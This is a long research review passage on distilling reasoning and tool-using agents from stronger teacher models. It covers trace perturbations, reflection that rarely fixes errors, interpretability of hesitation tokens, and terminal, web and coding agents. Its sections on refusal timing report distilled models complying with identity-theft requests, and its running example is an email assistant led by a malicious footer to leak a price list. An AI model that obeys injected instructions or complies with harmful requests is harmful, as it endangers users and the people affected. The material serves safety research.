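| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 85.6 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All reflective phrases removed | 86.6 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted except the final solution | 79.2 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
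| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 77.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the untrained student's average, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Wrong final answers did very little harm. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost, and the difference on MATH-500 is also only three problems. Shuffling the steps did much more harm, and the student then solved 37 fewer MATH-500 problems than it did with unaltered traces and 15 fewer than before training.

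The averaging argument may explain why the student tolerates traces with 70% random digits but collapses at 100%. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, a digit in the traces is still right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each of the nine wrong digits has probability 0.07. The right digit is still the most likely one, so training does little to stop a student that can already do arithmetic from writing it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and training pushes the student to write numbers at random.

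Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The collapse at 100% shows that this is too strong, but content does matter less than one would expect, probably because a 32B model can supply much of it. They did not repeat the alterations with a small student, which might copy wrong arithmetic that a larger one would not.

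Besides removing the structure, shuffling can teach students to use reflective words where they serve no purpose. More than 92% of the answers from students trained on shuffled traces opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The answers also referred back to calculations that did not exist. Similarly, a student trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted used reflective words 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate. By contrast, a student trained on traces that were intact except for the removal of reflective phrases kept most of its gain.

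### Why learning structure can be a real gain

In these traces, "structure" means that each step depends on the ones before it. The model tries an approach, tests the result against the problem, and changes course if the test fails. A student that can already carry out each step may still solve few problems because it never combines them in this way.

Suppose a student solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If it learns to check its result and start again up to twice, and the check is always right, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even though it has learned no new mathematics. If the check accepts every result, the chance stays at 30%, however carefully the student words the check. The gain depends on the check telling right results from wrong ones, and on the new attempts differing enough from the failed ones.

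Two results suggest that students do gain in this way. Li, Cao and colleagues sampled several short answers to each problem from students before fine-tuning and used the known solution to pick a correct one. After fine-tuning, the students did about as well with one long answer as they had with the best of 2 to 16 short ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which had solved less than 10% of OlympiadBench even with eight samples, gained very little from fine-tuning. *ReJump* (2025) finds that distilled models adopt their teacher's pattern of reasoning and have lower success rates than their base models, but reach higher final accuracy because they generate more solutions and more varied ones.

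A useful structure for the email assistant would be to read the message, work out who gave each instruction, compare each instruction with the user's request, and then choose a tool. A student that writes these steps in order has learned the form, but it has judgment only if its tool call depends on the result of the comparison.

### Whether reflection corrects errors

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, four of them distilled, and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. In more than 90% of cases, reflection either confirmed a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. It turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time for most models. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by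 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well reflection works, because many first answers were already right and left nothing to correct. A fairer measure is the chance that a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Kang, Deng and colleagues tested whether training can raise this chance. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had two correct traces from Qwen3-8B, one in which the model fixed a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of problems for which the student was trained on the trace with the correction.

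| Share of traces with a correction | Llama 8B: wrong answers fixed | Llama 8B: accuracy | Qwen 7B: wrong answers fixed | Qwen 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9 | 4.1% | 44.1 |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2 | 4.6% | 44.8 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3 | 4.5% | 43.1 |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6 | 4.3% | 44.4 |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6 | 3.6% | 44.1 |

Neither student got better at correcting itself after training on thousands of demonstrations of a model doing so. This is probably the most worrying result in the section for anyone who trains agents on corrected trajectories. The comparison is unusually well controlled, because all five datasets cover the same problems and every trace ends in the right answer.

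Training on traces with more reflection did improve students' first answers. In a separate experiment, Kang, Deng and colleagues cut traces off after one to six candidate answers and kept the total number of training tokens equal. Students trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better reflection for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra reflection shows the student several ways to solve each problem.

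These experiments have two weaknesses as tests of judgment. First, they do not count checks a student makes before its first candidate answer, when it may catch most of its slips. Second, the problems a student initially gets wrong are mostly hard ones, so even a student that checks its work well might fix few of them. Reflection after the first answer also helped somewhat. Stopping Qwen3-8B, itself a distilled model, at its first candidate answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

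Other studies mostly agree that reflection rarely repairs mistakes. *FoE* (2026) reports that large reasoning models correct very few of their errors by reflecting. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that checks after an answer largely repeat the earlier reasoning, although eliciting richer reflection can make some failed corrections succeed. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) partly disagrees. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reflected more often than the others it tested, and their reflective answers were more accurate. However, a correct answer that contains the words "check again" may have been correct before the check. When the study forced models to reconsider wrong answers, most fixed fewer than 5%.

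Distillation does not seem to be the only source of empty reflection. Kang, Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in both distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, when merely prompted to critique their own work, write text that looks like reflection and add new errors.

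### What makes a distilled model write "wait"

Looking inside a model can show what a reflective word depends on. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They approximated the change in the model's feed-forward layers with about 229,000 features, each a small computation that switches on for certain kinds of text. About 8% of the features they classified seemed directly related to reasoning, while far more concerned general language or technical subjects.

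In one example, the model correctly concludes that the answer to a competition problem is 70, but the most likely next word is "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction back through the network and found two main groups of features, one that makes hesitation words more likely and one that responds to formatting marks in the prompt. They found no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer, and no features that checked it or represented uncertainty about it.

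They then removed both groups, which make up 2.4% of the features. The rate of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and answers became less than half as long. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% (about two problems in 30) on the fourth, AIME 2025. This is good evidence that most of this model's hesitation contributes little to its accuracy, and it suggests a possible mechanism for Li, Yue and colleagues' finding that training on long traces mostly raises the rank of words such as "wait".

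The tracing does not rule out a real check. It covers only changes in the feed-forward layers, so it could miss a check that runs in the attention layers or one that the original model could already perform. It also covers only one 7B model.

### A shared subspace for long reasoning

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* asks what remains in a student's weights as its teacher gradually stops reasoning at length. Like Lan and colleagues, the researchers blended a reasoning model with a short-answer model, here at six ratios λ from 0 (all reasoning model) to 1 (all short-answer model). They did this with three pairs of models:

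- Pair A: two 1.5B Qwen models
- Pair B: two 4B Qwen models
- Pair C: two 8B Llama models

The researchers trained three students (Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B and OLMo 1B) on solutions from each blend. This gave nine combinations of pair and student, each tested at six ratios, for 54 data points. They used only mathematics problems that every blend in a pair could solve, so the problems were the same across the pair's blends and only the solutions differed.

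The researchers trained only added LoRA weights, called adapters, which can shift the output of each layer along at most 16 directions. This makes it possible to compare what different students learned. Let the columns of Uₜ be the directions of adapter t, and take the n adapters whose teachers still reasoned at length. Averaging over them gives

P = (1/n) Σ UₜUₜᵀ

The shared region consists of the directions v for which Pv = μv with μ > 0.5. Loosely, these are the directions these adapters mostly have in common, and they make up 5 to 8 of the 16.

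The blended teachers shortened their reasoning unevenly. In pair A, 91% of responses still contained a marked reasoning passage at λ = 0.2, and none did at λ = 0.4. The adapters' directions also changed most around this switch, but solutions shortened most there too, so the change could reflect length alone. Pair A helps separate the effects of format and length. Between λ = 0 and 0.2, its training solutions became about half as long while the teacher kept its reasoning format, and the adapters kept about half of the shared region. Between 0.2 and 0.4, solutions shortened by a similar proportion but the format disappeared, and the adapters kept only about a sixth.

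### Removing and transplanting the region

To test what the region does, the researchers removed it from students trained on the pure reasoning model. If V contains the region's directions and ΔW is the adapter's change to a layer, the edited change is

ΔW′ = (I − VVᵀ)ΔW

Markers of reflection, such as "wait" and "recheck", fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous level in all nine combinations. These are the average results on 200 MATH-500 problems:

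| Student | Markers per 1,000 words | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| Trained on the reasoning model | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| Same student, region removed | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |
| Same student, cut off at the same length | 15.0 | 1,076 | 16.0% |
| Trained on the short-answer model | 1.6 | 1,218 | 24.3% |

Removal raised accuracy by almost 11 points, but most of that gain only reversed damage from the training. Removal helped much more than cutting the student off at the same length and asking for an answer, so the excess length was not the only problem. It also worked on grade-school problems and graduate-level science questions, although the region came from students trained on competition mathematics.

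Transplanting the region produced the form of reasoning without a usable answer. The researchers added it to students trained on the short-answer model:

ΔW₁′ = ΔW₁ + β · VVᵀΔW₀

Here ΔW₀ comes from the student of the reasoning model and ΔW₁ from the student of the short-answer model. With β = 1, the transplant barely affected early markers in pairs A and C. With β = 2, markers appeared in the first 300 words in all nine combinations, on average more densely than in the students of the reasoning model. But the students completed only 0% to 23% of their answers, down from 78% to 96% before the transplant. Most answers ended in a loop. Asked how many divisors 196 has, one student began with "Hmm" and what looked like a plan, then repeated a false factorization of 196 until it ran out of tokens. With the region removed, a student of the reasoning model gave a short, correct answer to the same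 question.

The controls weaken the case that the region is specific to reflection. The region accounts for 47% to 72% of the adapter's total squared change, so removing it takes away much of what the student learned. The researchers therefore compared removing it with removing other parts of the adapter. The table shows the share of markers that remained, averaged over three students.

| What was removed | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
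|---|---|---|---|
| Shared region | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Largest components, matched in size | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Random directions in the adapter, matched in size | 29% | 4% | 24% |
| Directions outside the region | 68% | 51% | 118% |

In pair B, random directions worked almost as well as the region. The researchers conclude that the region clearly outperforms the adapter's largest components only in pair A and for one student in pair C. The last row is also a weaker control than it looks, because some students had too little change outside the region to match its size. Transplanting the whole adapter at the same strength also restored the early markers in eight of the nine combinations. In pairs B and C, removing the region returned students to within 1.3 points of their untrained accuracy, so the region may hold most of what the teacher added, not just reasoning.

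The students' poor performance also limits the findings. They scored lower than they had before training at 41 of the 54 points, including six of the nine combinations with the short-answer teacher. The researchers note that the students may be in the early performance dip that Luo and colleagues found with small datasets. The experiment therefore shows what students store when distillation goes badly. A successful student might store the markers and the ability to use them together, or in entirely different places. The researchers also studied only students of up to 1B parameters, relied mainly on counts of reflective words, and chose the count of early markers after seeing that the transplants looped.

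### Where reasoning models refuse

The experiments above concern mathematics. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) addresses a similar question about safety: at what point in its reasoning does a model settle on refusing a harmful request? The study covers three distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about a safety policy.

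They first gave each model 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, sampled five reasoning traces per request, and sampled five answers per trace. Answers varied much less when the trace was fixed, so the reasoning does affect whether the model refuses. They then chose 32 requests per model that the model refused after one trace but answered after another. For each request, they cut a trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model continue from each point ten times. If all ten continuations lead to the same outcome, the text so far has in effect determined whether the model refuses.

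In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning trace was often enough to determine whether the model complied with a harmful request. On a request for identity theft instructions, the model's average score was 0.98, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), when the trace opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime. The score fell to 0.00 when the trace opened by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, the outcome developed gradually over the trace.

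The form of the opening sentence seems to determine whether the model refuses. The request was equally harmful each time, so a model with judgment should have refused it regardless of the opening. The second opening may reflect a real insight, since it treats the request as coming from another person whose purpose matters, but the model reached that insight only some of the time, by chance, and did not recover when it missed it. The researchers chose the 32 requests because their outcomes varied with the trace, so the result does not show how often an opening sentence decides a refusal in general.

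Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible cause, since a student that imitates traces might learn reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function". *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives some independent reason to expect training methods to differ. It finds that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Knowing when to use an ability is close to what judgment means here, though the study does not test refusals.

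Comparing two models can't establish the cause, however. GPT-OSS-20B is larger, comes from another developer and had explicit safety training, while DeepSeek documents none for its distilled models. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the size difference as a limitation. A better test would be to train one copy of a base model on a teacher's refusals and another by reinforcement learning on the same requests, then compare how early each settles on an outcome.

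### Using these methods to test for judgment

None of these experiments gave a model tools or compared dangerous states with harmless ones. Developers could adapt each method to the email assistant, but each would test something different.

Altering the training data can show whether a student uses the link between a situation and its correction. Developers could train one student on the original corrected trajectories and another on a version that randomly shuffles which messages, dangerous or harmless, the agent stops at. Both students would see the same number of refusals. If they had the same d′ afterwards, the first would have learned nothing from the corrections about when to stop. This test resembles the control with unrelated "I don't know" labels and needs no access to the model's internals, but it would not show how the student makes the decision.

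Editing the weights can show which learned changes a behavior depends on. If an edited assistant stops writing warnings about footers but still withholds the price list, it didn't need the warnings to make that decision. If it instead starts sending the list in dangerous states, the edit may have removed what it uses to tell dangerous states from harmless ones, or may only have made it less ready to stop, which would also reduce over-refusal in harmless states. The evidence for the first explanation would be stronger if d′ fell and if removing an equal amount of other learned change did not have the same effect.

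Resampling from partial traces can show at what point the text settles the outcome, but an early decision is not necessarily a bad one. A good assistant might recognize a malicious footer at once. Developers could test whether the assistant is responding to the sentence or to the situation by inserting the remark "this instruction did not come from the user" into a run where the user did ask for the file. An assistant with judgment should notice that the remark is false and send the file. They could also start the assistant from a draft that already has the price list attached and see whether it removes the attachment before sending. The student might never write the inserted sentence in that state, though, so developers would also need to count how often it makes the same mistake without the insertion.

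## Experiments with tool-using agents trained on stronger agents' trajectories

An agent often has to gather information before it acts, by reading a file or opening a record, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything the student needs. If the teacher skips this step, the student may learn an action without learning how to tell whether it is right. The experiments below bear on whether that matters, but they all measure competence, meaning the share of tasks that the trained agent completes. None measures how often the agent does harm or refuses harmless requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

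### Four teachers at a terminal

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained student models to complete tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal. They used a language model to turn questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks, each with an instruction, input files, a reference solution and automatic tests. They kept the 15,389 of 36,846 tasks whose reference solution passed the tests. At each turn, an agent writes a short analysis, a plan and some commands, then reads what the terminal prints.

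To compare four teachers on equal terms, the researchers used about 8,100 tasks that all four had solved, with one successful trajectory per task from each teacher. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as students and tested them on the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 2.5% and Qwen3-32B scored 3.4%. The measures in the last two columns of the table are explained below.

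| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per run | 8B student | 32B student | Targeted Observation Ratio | Final training loss (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 2.5% | 0.063 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 | 7.3% | 0.070 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 6.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 13.4% | 0.183 |

Students did worst when trained by the teacher that was best at solving the tasks, and best when trained by the weakest solver. The gaps are small in absolute terms. In 267 attempts per student, the 32B student succeeded about 55 times after learning from DeepSeek and 41 times after learning from Claude. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points on the same benchmark, with three runs per task, for scores between about 6% and 11%. Luck in the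 test runs is therefore unlikely to explain the 5-point gap between Claude's and DeepSeek's 8B students, but it could easily explain the 1-point gap between GLM-5's and DeepSeek's 32B students. The paper also concludes, from its own experiments with terminal and coding agents, that the model with the best benchmark score is not necessarily the best teacher.

Kajitsuka and colleagues' objection to shared problems applies here too, because the filter discards tasks that only the stronger teacher can solve, though it discards little in this case. Although the two teachers are far apart on the benchmark, Claude solved 88.7% of the Stack Overflow tasks that produced the training data and DeepSeek solved about 84%, so Claude could have supplied only about 1.06 times as many successful runs.

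### The Targeted Observation Ratio

Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success as a teacher to how often it inspects its surroundings. It lists folders, reads files and checks results where Claude often goes straight to the edit. The researchers measure one part of this habit with the Targeted Observation Ratio:

TOR = (actions that follow an observation of the same or a related path) / (all actions)

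An observation is a command that only reads, such as listing a folder. An action changes a file, installs something or runs a program. Listing a folder counts as support for creating a file inside it, and reading a script counts as support for running it. Here is a constructed run with five actions:

| Command | Type | Earlier look at the same or a related path? |
|---|---|---|
| List the folder "data" | Observation | |
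| Create "data/clean.csv" | Action | Yes |
| Install a Python package | Action | No |
| Read "convert.py" | Observation | |
| Edit "convert.py" | Action | Yes |
| Delete "old/report.csv" | Action | No |
| Overwrite "settings.yaml" | Action | No |
| Read "settings.yaml" | Observation | |

Two of the five actions have support, so the ratio is 40%. The last command doesn't raise the ratio because it comes after the overwrite. If the agent had read the settings first, the ratio would be 60%.

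The ratio does not measure whether an action needed the observation or whether the agent used what it saw. It also misses much of DeepSeek's checking, because it counts only observations made before an action. When a DeepSeek turn contained both observation and action commands, the observations came only after the actions in 48% of cases and only before them in 30%. Even DeepSeek's ratio is 13.4%, so most of its actions had no matching observation before them.

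The four teachers rank in the same order by ratio as by their 32B students' scores. With only four teachers, an unrelated measure would match that order one time in 24. The case for the explanation therefore depends on experiments that change the trajectories.

### Length and recovery from errors

DeepSeek's runs were nearly twice as long as Claude's, so its students trained on more turns and may have seen more mistakes corrected. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then compared its shortest and longest successful runs on the same tasks. The longest runs averaged 12.2 turns, against 8.9 for the shortest, and had more turns with errors. Students trained on the longest runs scored slightly lower, at 5.2% against 6.0% for the 8B model and 12.7% against 13.9% for the 32B model. These differences are within noise, but there is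 no sign that extra length helps. Raoof and colleagues found that keeping the runs with more turns improved their training data, but such a filter may also favor harder tasks. Comparing runs on the same tasks rules out that effect.

Both of DeepSeek's sets were long, however. The comparison does not show whether runs of three or four turns, like Claude's, are too short.

Recovery from errors does not explain the result either. Yang, Tao and colleagues found 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run contained an error message, and trained new students on those alone. With about a fifth of the data, the 32B student trained on DeepSeek's runs scored 19.1%, down from 20.6%, while the other three students' scores fell by 4 to 6 points. The DeepSeek student's lead over the one trained on Claude's runs grew to 8.6 points.

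### Seeing the evidence and learning to look for it

The researchers' explanation is that a student learns better when the trajectory shows what each action was based on. For example, a teacher might change a port number from 80 to 8080. If the teacher read the settings file first, the student can connect the new number to the file, but if the teacher guessed correctly, the student can only memorize the number, like the student that couldn't see its teacher's list of signatories.

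The masking experiment is the strongest support for this idea, but it also means the idea needs revising. The researchers removed every turn that contained only observations from the loss on DeepSeek's trajectories. Those turns and their results stayed in the text, so the evidence was still in the student's context when it trained on later actions. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%.

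Seeing the evidence during training was not enough for these students to do well, because they were not trained to obtain it. A masked student learns to write 8080 after the settings file has appeared in its context, but it is not trained to open the file. When it works alone, it may therefore never see the file.

Masking also removed about 40% of the turns from training, which could have lowered the score by itself. A second experiment controlled for this. Masking half of the targeted observations lowered the 32B student's score to 17.2%, whereas masking the same number of untargeted ones lowered it only to 19.7%. The 2.5-point difference is about seven attempts, so it supports the explanation only weakly.

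Selecting trajectories by their observation ratio had a modest effect. On the hard tasks, the 32B student scored 14.6% when trained on DeepSeek's high-ratio runs, 13.8% with random runs and 11.8% with low-ratio runs. The ratio does not predict scores precisely within this pool. The longest runs from the earlier test had a higher ratio than the random runs (14.8% against 13.5%) but produced a weaker student.

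A change to the teacher's prompt had a larger effect. The researchers told Claude to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before writing anything, and collected new runs on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%. Claude also solved more of the Stack Overflow tasks (95.4%, up from 88.7%), so becoming a better teacher did not hurt its own performance. Claude had written the tasks, which may be one reason it originally looked around so little.

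The researchers also trained both students on 2,500 DeepSeek runs that had failed to solve their tasks. The 32B student reached 16.1%, slightly more than with 8,100 successful runs from Claude, but the 8B student reached only 3.5%, barely above its untrained score. The same 8B model had reached 7.9% with 1,700 error-free runs, so a shortage of data does not explain its low score here. The larger student could apparently learn useful procedures from failed runs, although those runs also came from harder tasks.

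### Familiar wording and unfamiliar behavior

The students learned the most from DeepSeek, although its trajectories were the hardest for them to imitate. The training loss on those trajectories was about 2.6 times that of any other teacher's, while Qwen3.5-Plus, from the students' own model family, had one of the lowest losses. This makes it less likely that the students learned more from DeepSeek because it writes more like they do. Yang, Tao and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's habit of inspecting first was far from what the students would have done.

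Experiments with web agents show that style can still matter. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a teacher find the first mistake in a student's failed run and rewrite the run from that point. The student's perplexity on the teacher's rewritten reasoning was up to ten times its perplexity on its own text, but it was much lower on the corrected actions. The actions made up only a few percent of the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning would mostly have trained the student to copy the teacher's wording.

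Ishmam and Marino trained student agents on a teacher's corrections that kept each student's own way of writing plans. In one example, a shopping agent had bought its first product and needed to return to the shop page. The teacher's ordinary correction added that step but also rewrote the plan in a different layout, while the version used for training added the step and kept the student's format. The training also gave more weight to reasoning that made the right action more likely, and kept the rest close to the student's existing style. These students completed 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points more tasks than students trained with the alternatives, which included plain imitation. The gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

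The two studies are consistent if student models benefit from unfamiliar decisions expressed in familiar wording. Average loss cannot identify such data, because unfamiliar wording and useful new behavior both raise it.

### Web agents that learned more from the better solver

Lù and Reddy (2026) obtained a seemingly opposite result in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*. They trained an 8B student on successful runs from one of three Gemini models and tested it on 381 tasks from WebArena, a collection of self-hosted websites.

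| Teacher | Success on the training tasks, by site | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69–85% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45–68% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16–46% | 24.9% |

The teacher that solved the most training tasks produced the best student. Each teacher contributed its trajectories for the tasks it had solved, so the datasets differed in size and difficulty. Dataset size explains little of the gap between the two Pro models' students, because Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied only 9% fewer steps than Gemini 3 Pro. General ability doesn't explain the gap either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on WebArena.

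In the terminal study, the teachers solved similar shares of the training tasks, and the researchers then removed the remaining difference. A developer choosing a teacher should therefore first check how often each candidate succeeds on the training tasks. If two candidates succeed about equally often, how they work may determine which is the better teacher. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to both how often a candidate succeeds on those tasks and how it works.

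Lù and Reddy also found that training on failed runs hurt performance. Their main student, a 9B-parameter model, scored 41.5% when trained only on successful runs and 37.0% when the training data also included failed ones. The terminal study's 8B student showed the same pattern, which suggests caution about training models of this size on failed runs.

### Expert takeovers in the middle of a run

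Full teacher runs seldom cover the situations that a student gets into, where early mistakes can compound. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a shift toward guidance on the histories that students reach. In one such method, which Lauffer and colleagues call on-policy expert corrections, an expert takes over partway through the student's run. The student works on a software bug until a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30. The expert then finishes the run from the same history, converted into the expert's format, and the student trains only on the expert's turns. The researchers discard runs that fail the project's tests, end before the switch, or repeat themselves too much.

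In one example, the student spent 29 turns rereading the same few files in pieces. The expert then took over, finished reading the relevant file, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and fixed it.

The 32B student had already trained on 2,000 expert runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the expert. These are its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Further training | Issues resolved |
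|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full runs | 40.0% |
| Same as above, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Same as above, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

(The last two rows each change one thing relative to the 40.0% run.)

With about the same number of runs, takeovers raised the score by 4 points, or 20 issues, which is a useful but not very certain gain. The effect of masking the student's own turns is clearer. When the researchers left those turns in the loss, almost all of the improvement disappeared, even though every run ended in a working fix.

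The 7B student learned from a 32B open model and reached 20.8%. Lauffer and colleagues report a relative improvement over plain imitation of 14% for the 7B student and 13% for the 32B student. On a smaller set of issues, the 7B student scored 17% with or without masking, but its score fell to 11% without filtering for repetition.

The timing of the switch had little measurable effect. Students scored 31.0% when the expert took over within the first 7 turns and 32.6% when it took over after turn 15, a difference of eight issues.

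Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared takeovers with a more gradual mixture. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student's or the teacher's action goes ahead, and the teacher's share shrinks as training proceeds. The student always trains on what the teacher would have done. These are the scores on 466 of the SWE-bench issues:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
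|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Full teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Takeover | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

This is independent evidence that training in the student's own states helps, and that a single handover to the teacher is not the best way to do it. Once a teacher takes over, its choices soon determine which states the run reaches. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) avoids this by having the teacher correct the first error and then letting the student continue. It also argues against having a teacher judge every step, because many actions can be judged right or wrong only later.

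Li, Qiang and colleagues' data may also show a student copying its teacher's behavior without learning its judgment. Training on full teacher runs raised the share of issues for which the 4B student submitted a fix from 52% to 98%, but the share of submitted fixes that worked rose only from about 21% to 23%. The student learned to submit fixes like its teacher much more than it learned to tell whether they were ready. Some of this is still a real gain, since the extra fixes probably came from harder issues. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a distilled coding agent's successful runs shared 0.204 of its teacher's tool-use patterns and its failed runs shared 0.193, so similarity to the teacher was barely related to success.

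### A small agent with 404 short demonstrations

A very small agent can learn a lot if the text it is trained to write is short. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, Gan (2026) trained a 1.7B student on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions and types commands such as "go to microwave 1". The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-v4-pro, which completed 88.1% of the 134 unseen test tasks. Gan kept the demonstrated actions the same and varied the other text the student had to write. The table gives the mean success rate over three training runs.

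| Training target and way of acting | 98 demonstrations | 200 | 404 | 808 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and action, written freely | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 16.4% |
| Same student, choosing its action from a list | 1.5% | 30.8% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Action only, chosen from a list | 42.5% | 48.0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| Task stage and action, chosen from a list | 48.0% | 67.7% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

With 404 demonstrations, the student that learned only the teacher's actions reached 72.4%. The student that also learned the teacher's reasoning reached 5.0%, mostly because it often wrote commands that the program couldn't read. Letting it choose from a list of permitted actions closed much of the difference, but it still scored 24 points lower than the actions-only student. This fits the learnability gap and shows that a weak student can follow a strong teacher's decisions even when it can't reproduce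 the teacher's written reasoning.

ALFWorld gives the agent a list of every action it may take, and the student only has to rank them, which makes this task much easier than most real ones. An email assistant, for example, has to specify the recipient, message and attachment on its own.

Removing the reasoning does not generally help either. The score of Lù and Reddy's 9B web agent fell from 41.5% to 33.6% when they removed it. The length of the reasoning probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because it was roughly similar in both, perhaps 250 to 300 tokens per step. Differences in the students' sizes and the list of permitted actions are more likely reasons. In the terminal and mathematics experiments, a teacher's brevity hurt the student's performance when it removed steps the student needed.

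With 200 demonstrations, adding one-word labels for three task stages (finding an object, processing it and delivering it) raised success from 48.0% to 67.7%. Much of the difference came after the student had picked up an object that needed heating. It went on to heat the object in 55 of 58 cases with labels and in 30 of 56 without them.

Gan then shuffled the labels among the training steps, so that they no longer matched the situation. On a separate set of familiar tasks, success fell from 55.2% to 37.6%, so the student had used the link between label and situation, not just the extra word. For one training run, Gan also measured how often each student chose the same next action as an expert when given a recorded history. They did so almost equally often, 48.4% of the time with the right labels and 49.1% with shuffled ones. When they acted for themselves, the student trained on the right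 labels completed 55.2% of the tasks and the other completed 31.0%.

### Implications for corrected safety trajectories

The most useful lesson for the email assistant is to look before acting. A strong teacher may recognize an unapproved recipient from a detail in an earlier message and stop at once. A weaker student might learn more if the teacher opened the recipient's record before stopping. The experiment with Claude suggests that a sentence in the teacher's prompt could be enough to make the teacher do this.

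Whether an agent checks before or after acting matters more for safety than for competence. A terminal agent that overwrites a file and then finds an error can usually write the file again, but an assistant that learns to check the recipient only after sending a price list may be unable to take it back. Developers could compute the Targeted Observation Ratio only for actions the agent can't undo, and require it to be 100%.

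A student might also learn to inspect without using the result, opening the recipient's record every time but sending the file whatever the record contains. The terminal study did not test for this. Evaluators could keep a run the same up to the inspection, change the record from "signed" to "not signed", and see whether the next action changes. Gan's results suggest also letting the agent finish the run, because an agent can agree with an expert on single steps and still behave very differently over a whole run.

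Takeovers need a similar adjustment. If the expert takes over at a random turn, the student may have already leaked the file, and the expert can then only report the leak. Developers would need to place some takeovers just before the irreversible step, for example when the student has attached the price list but not sent it. Keeping only successful runs is a weak filter here, just as keeping only runs that passed the tests did not remove the repetitive ones.

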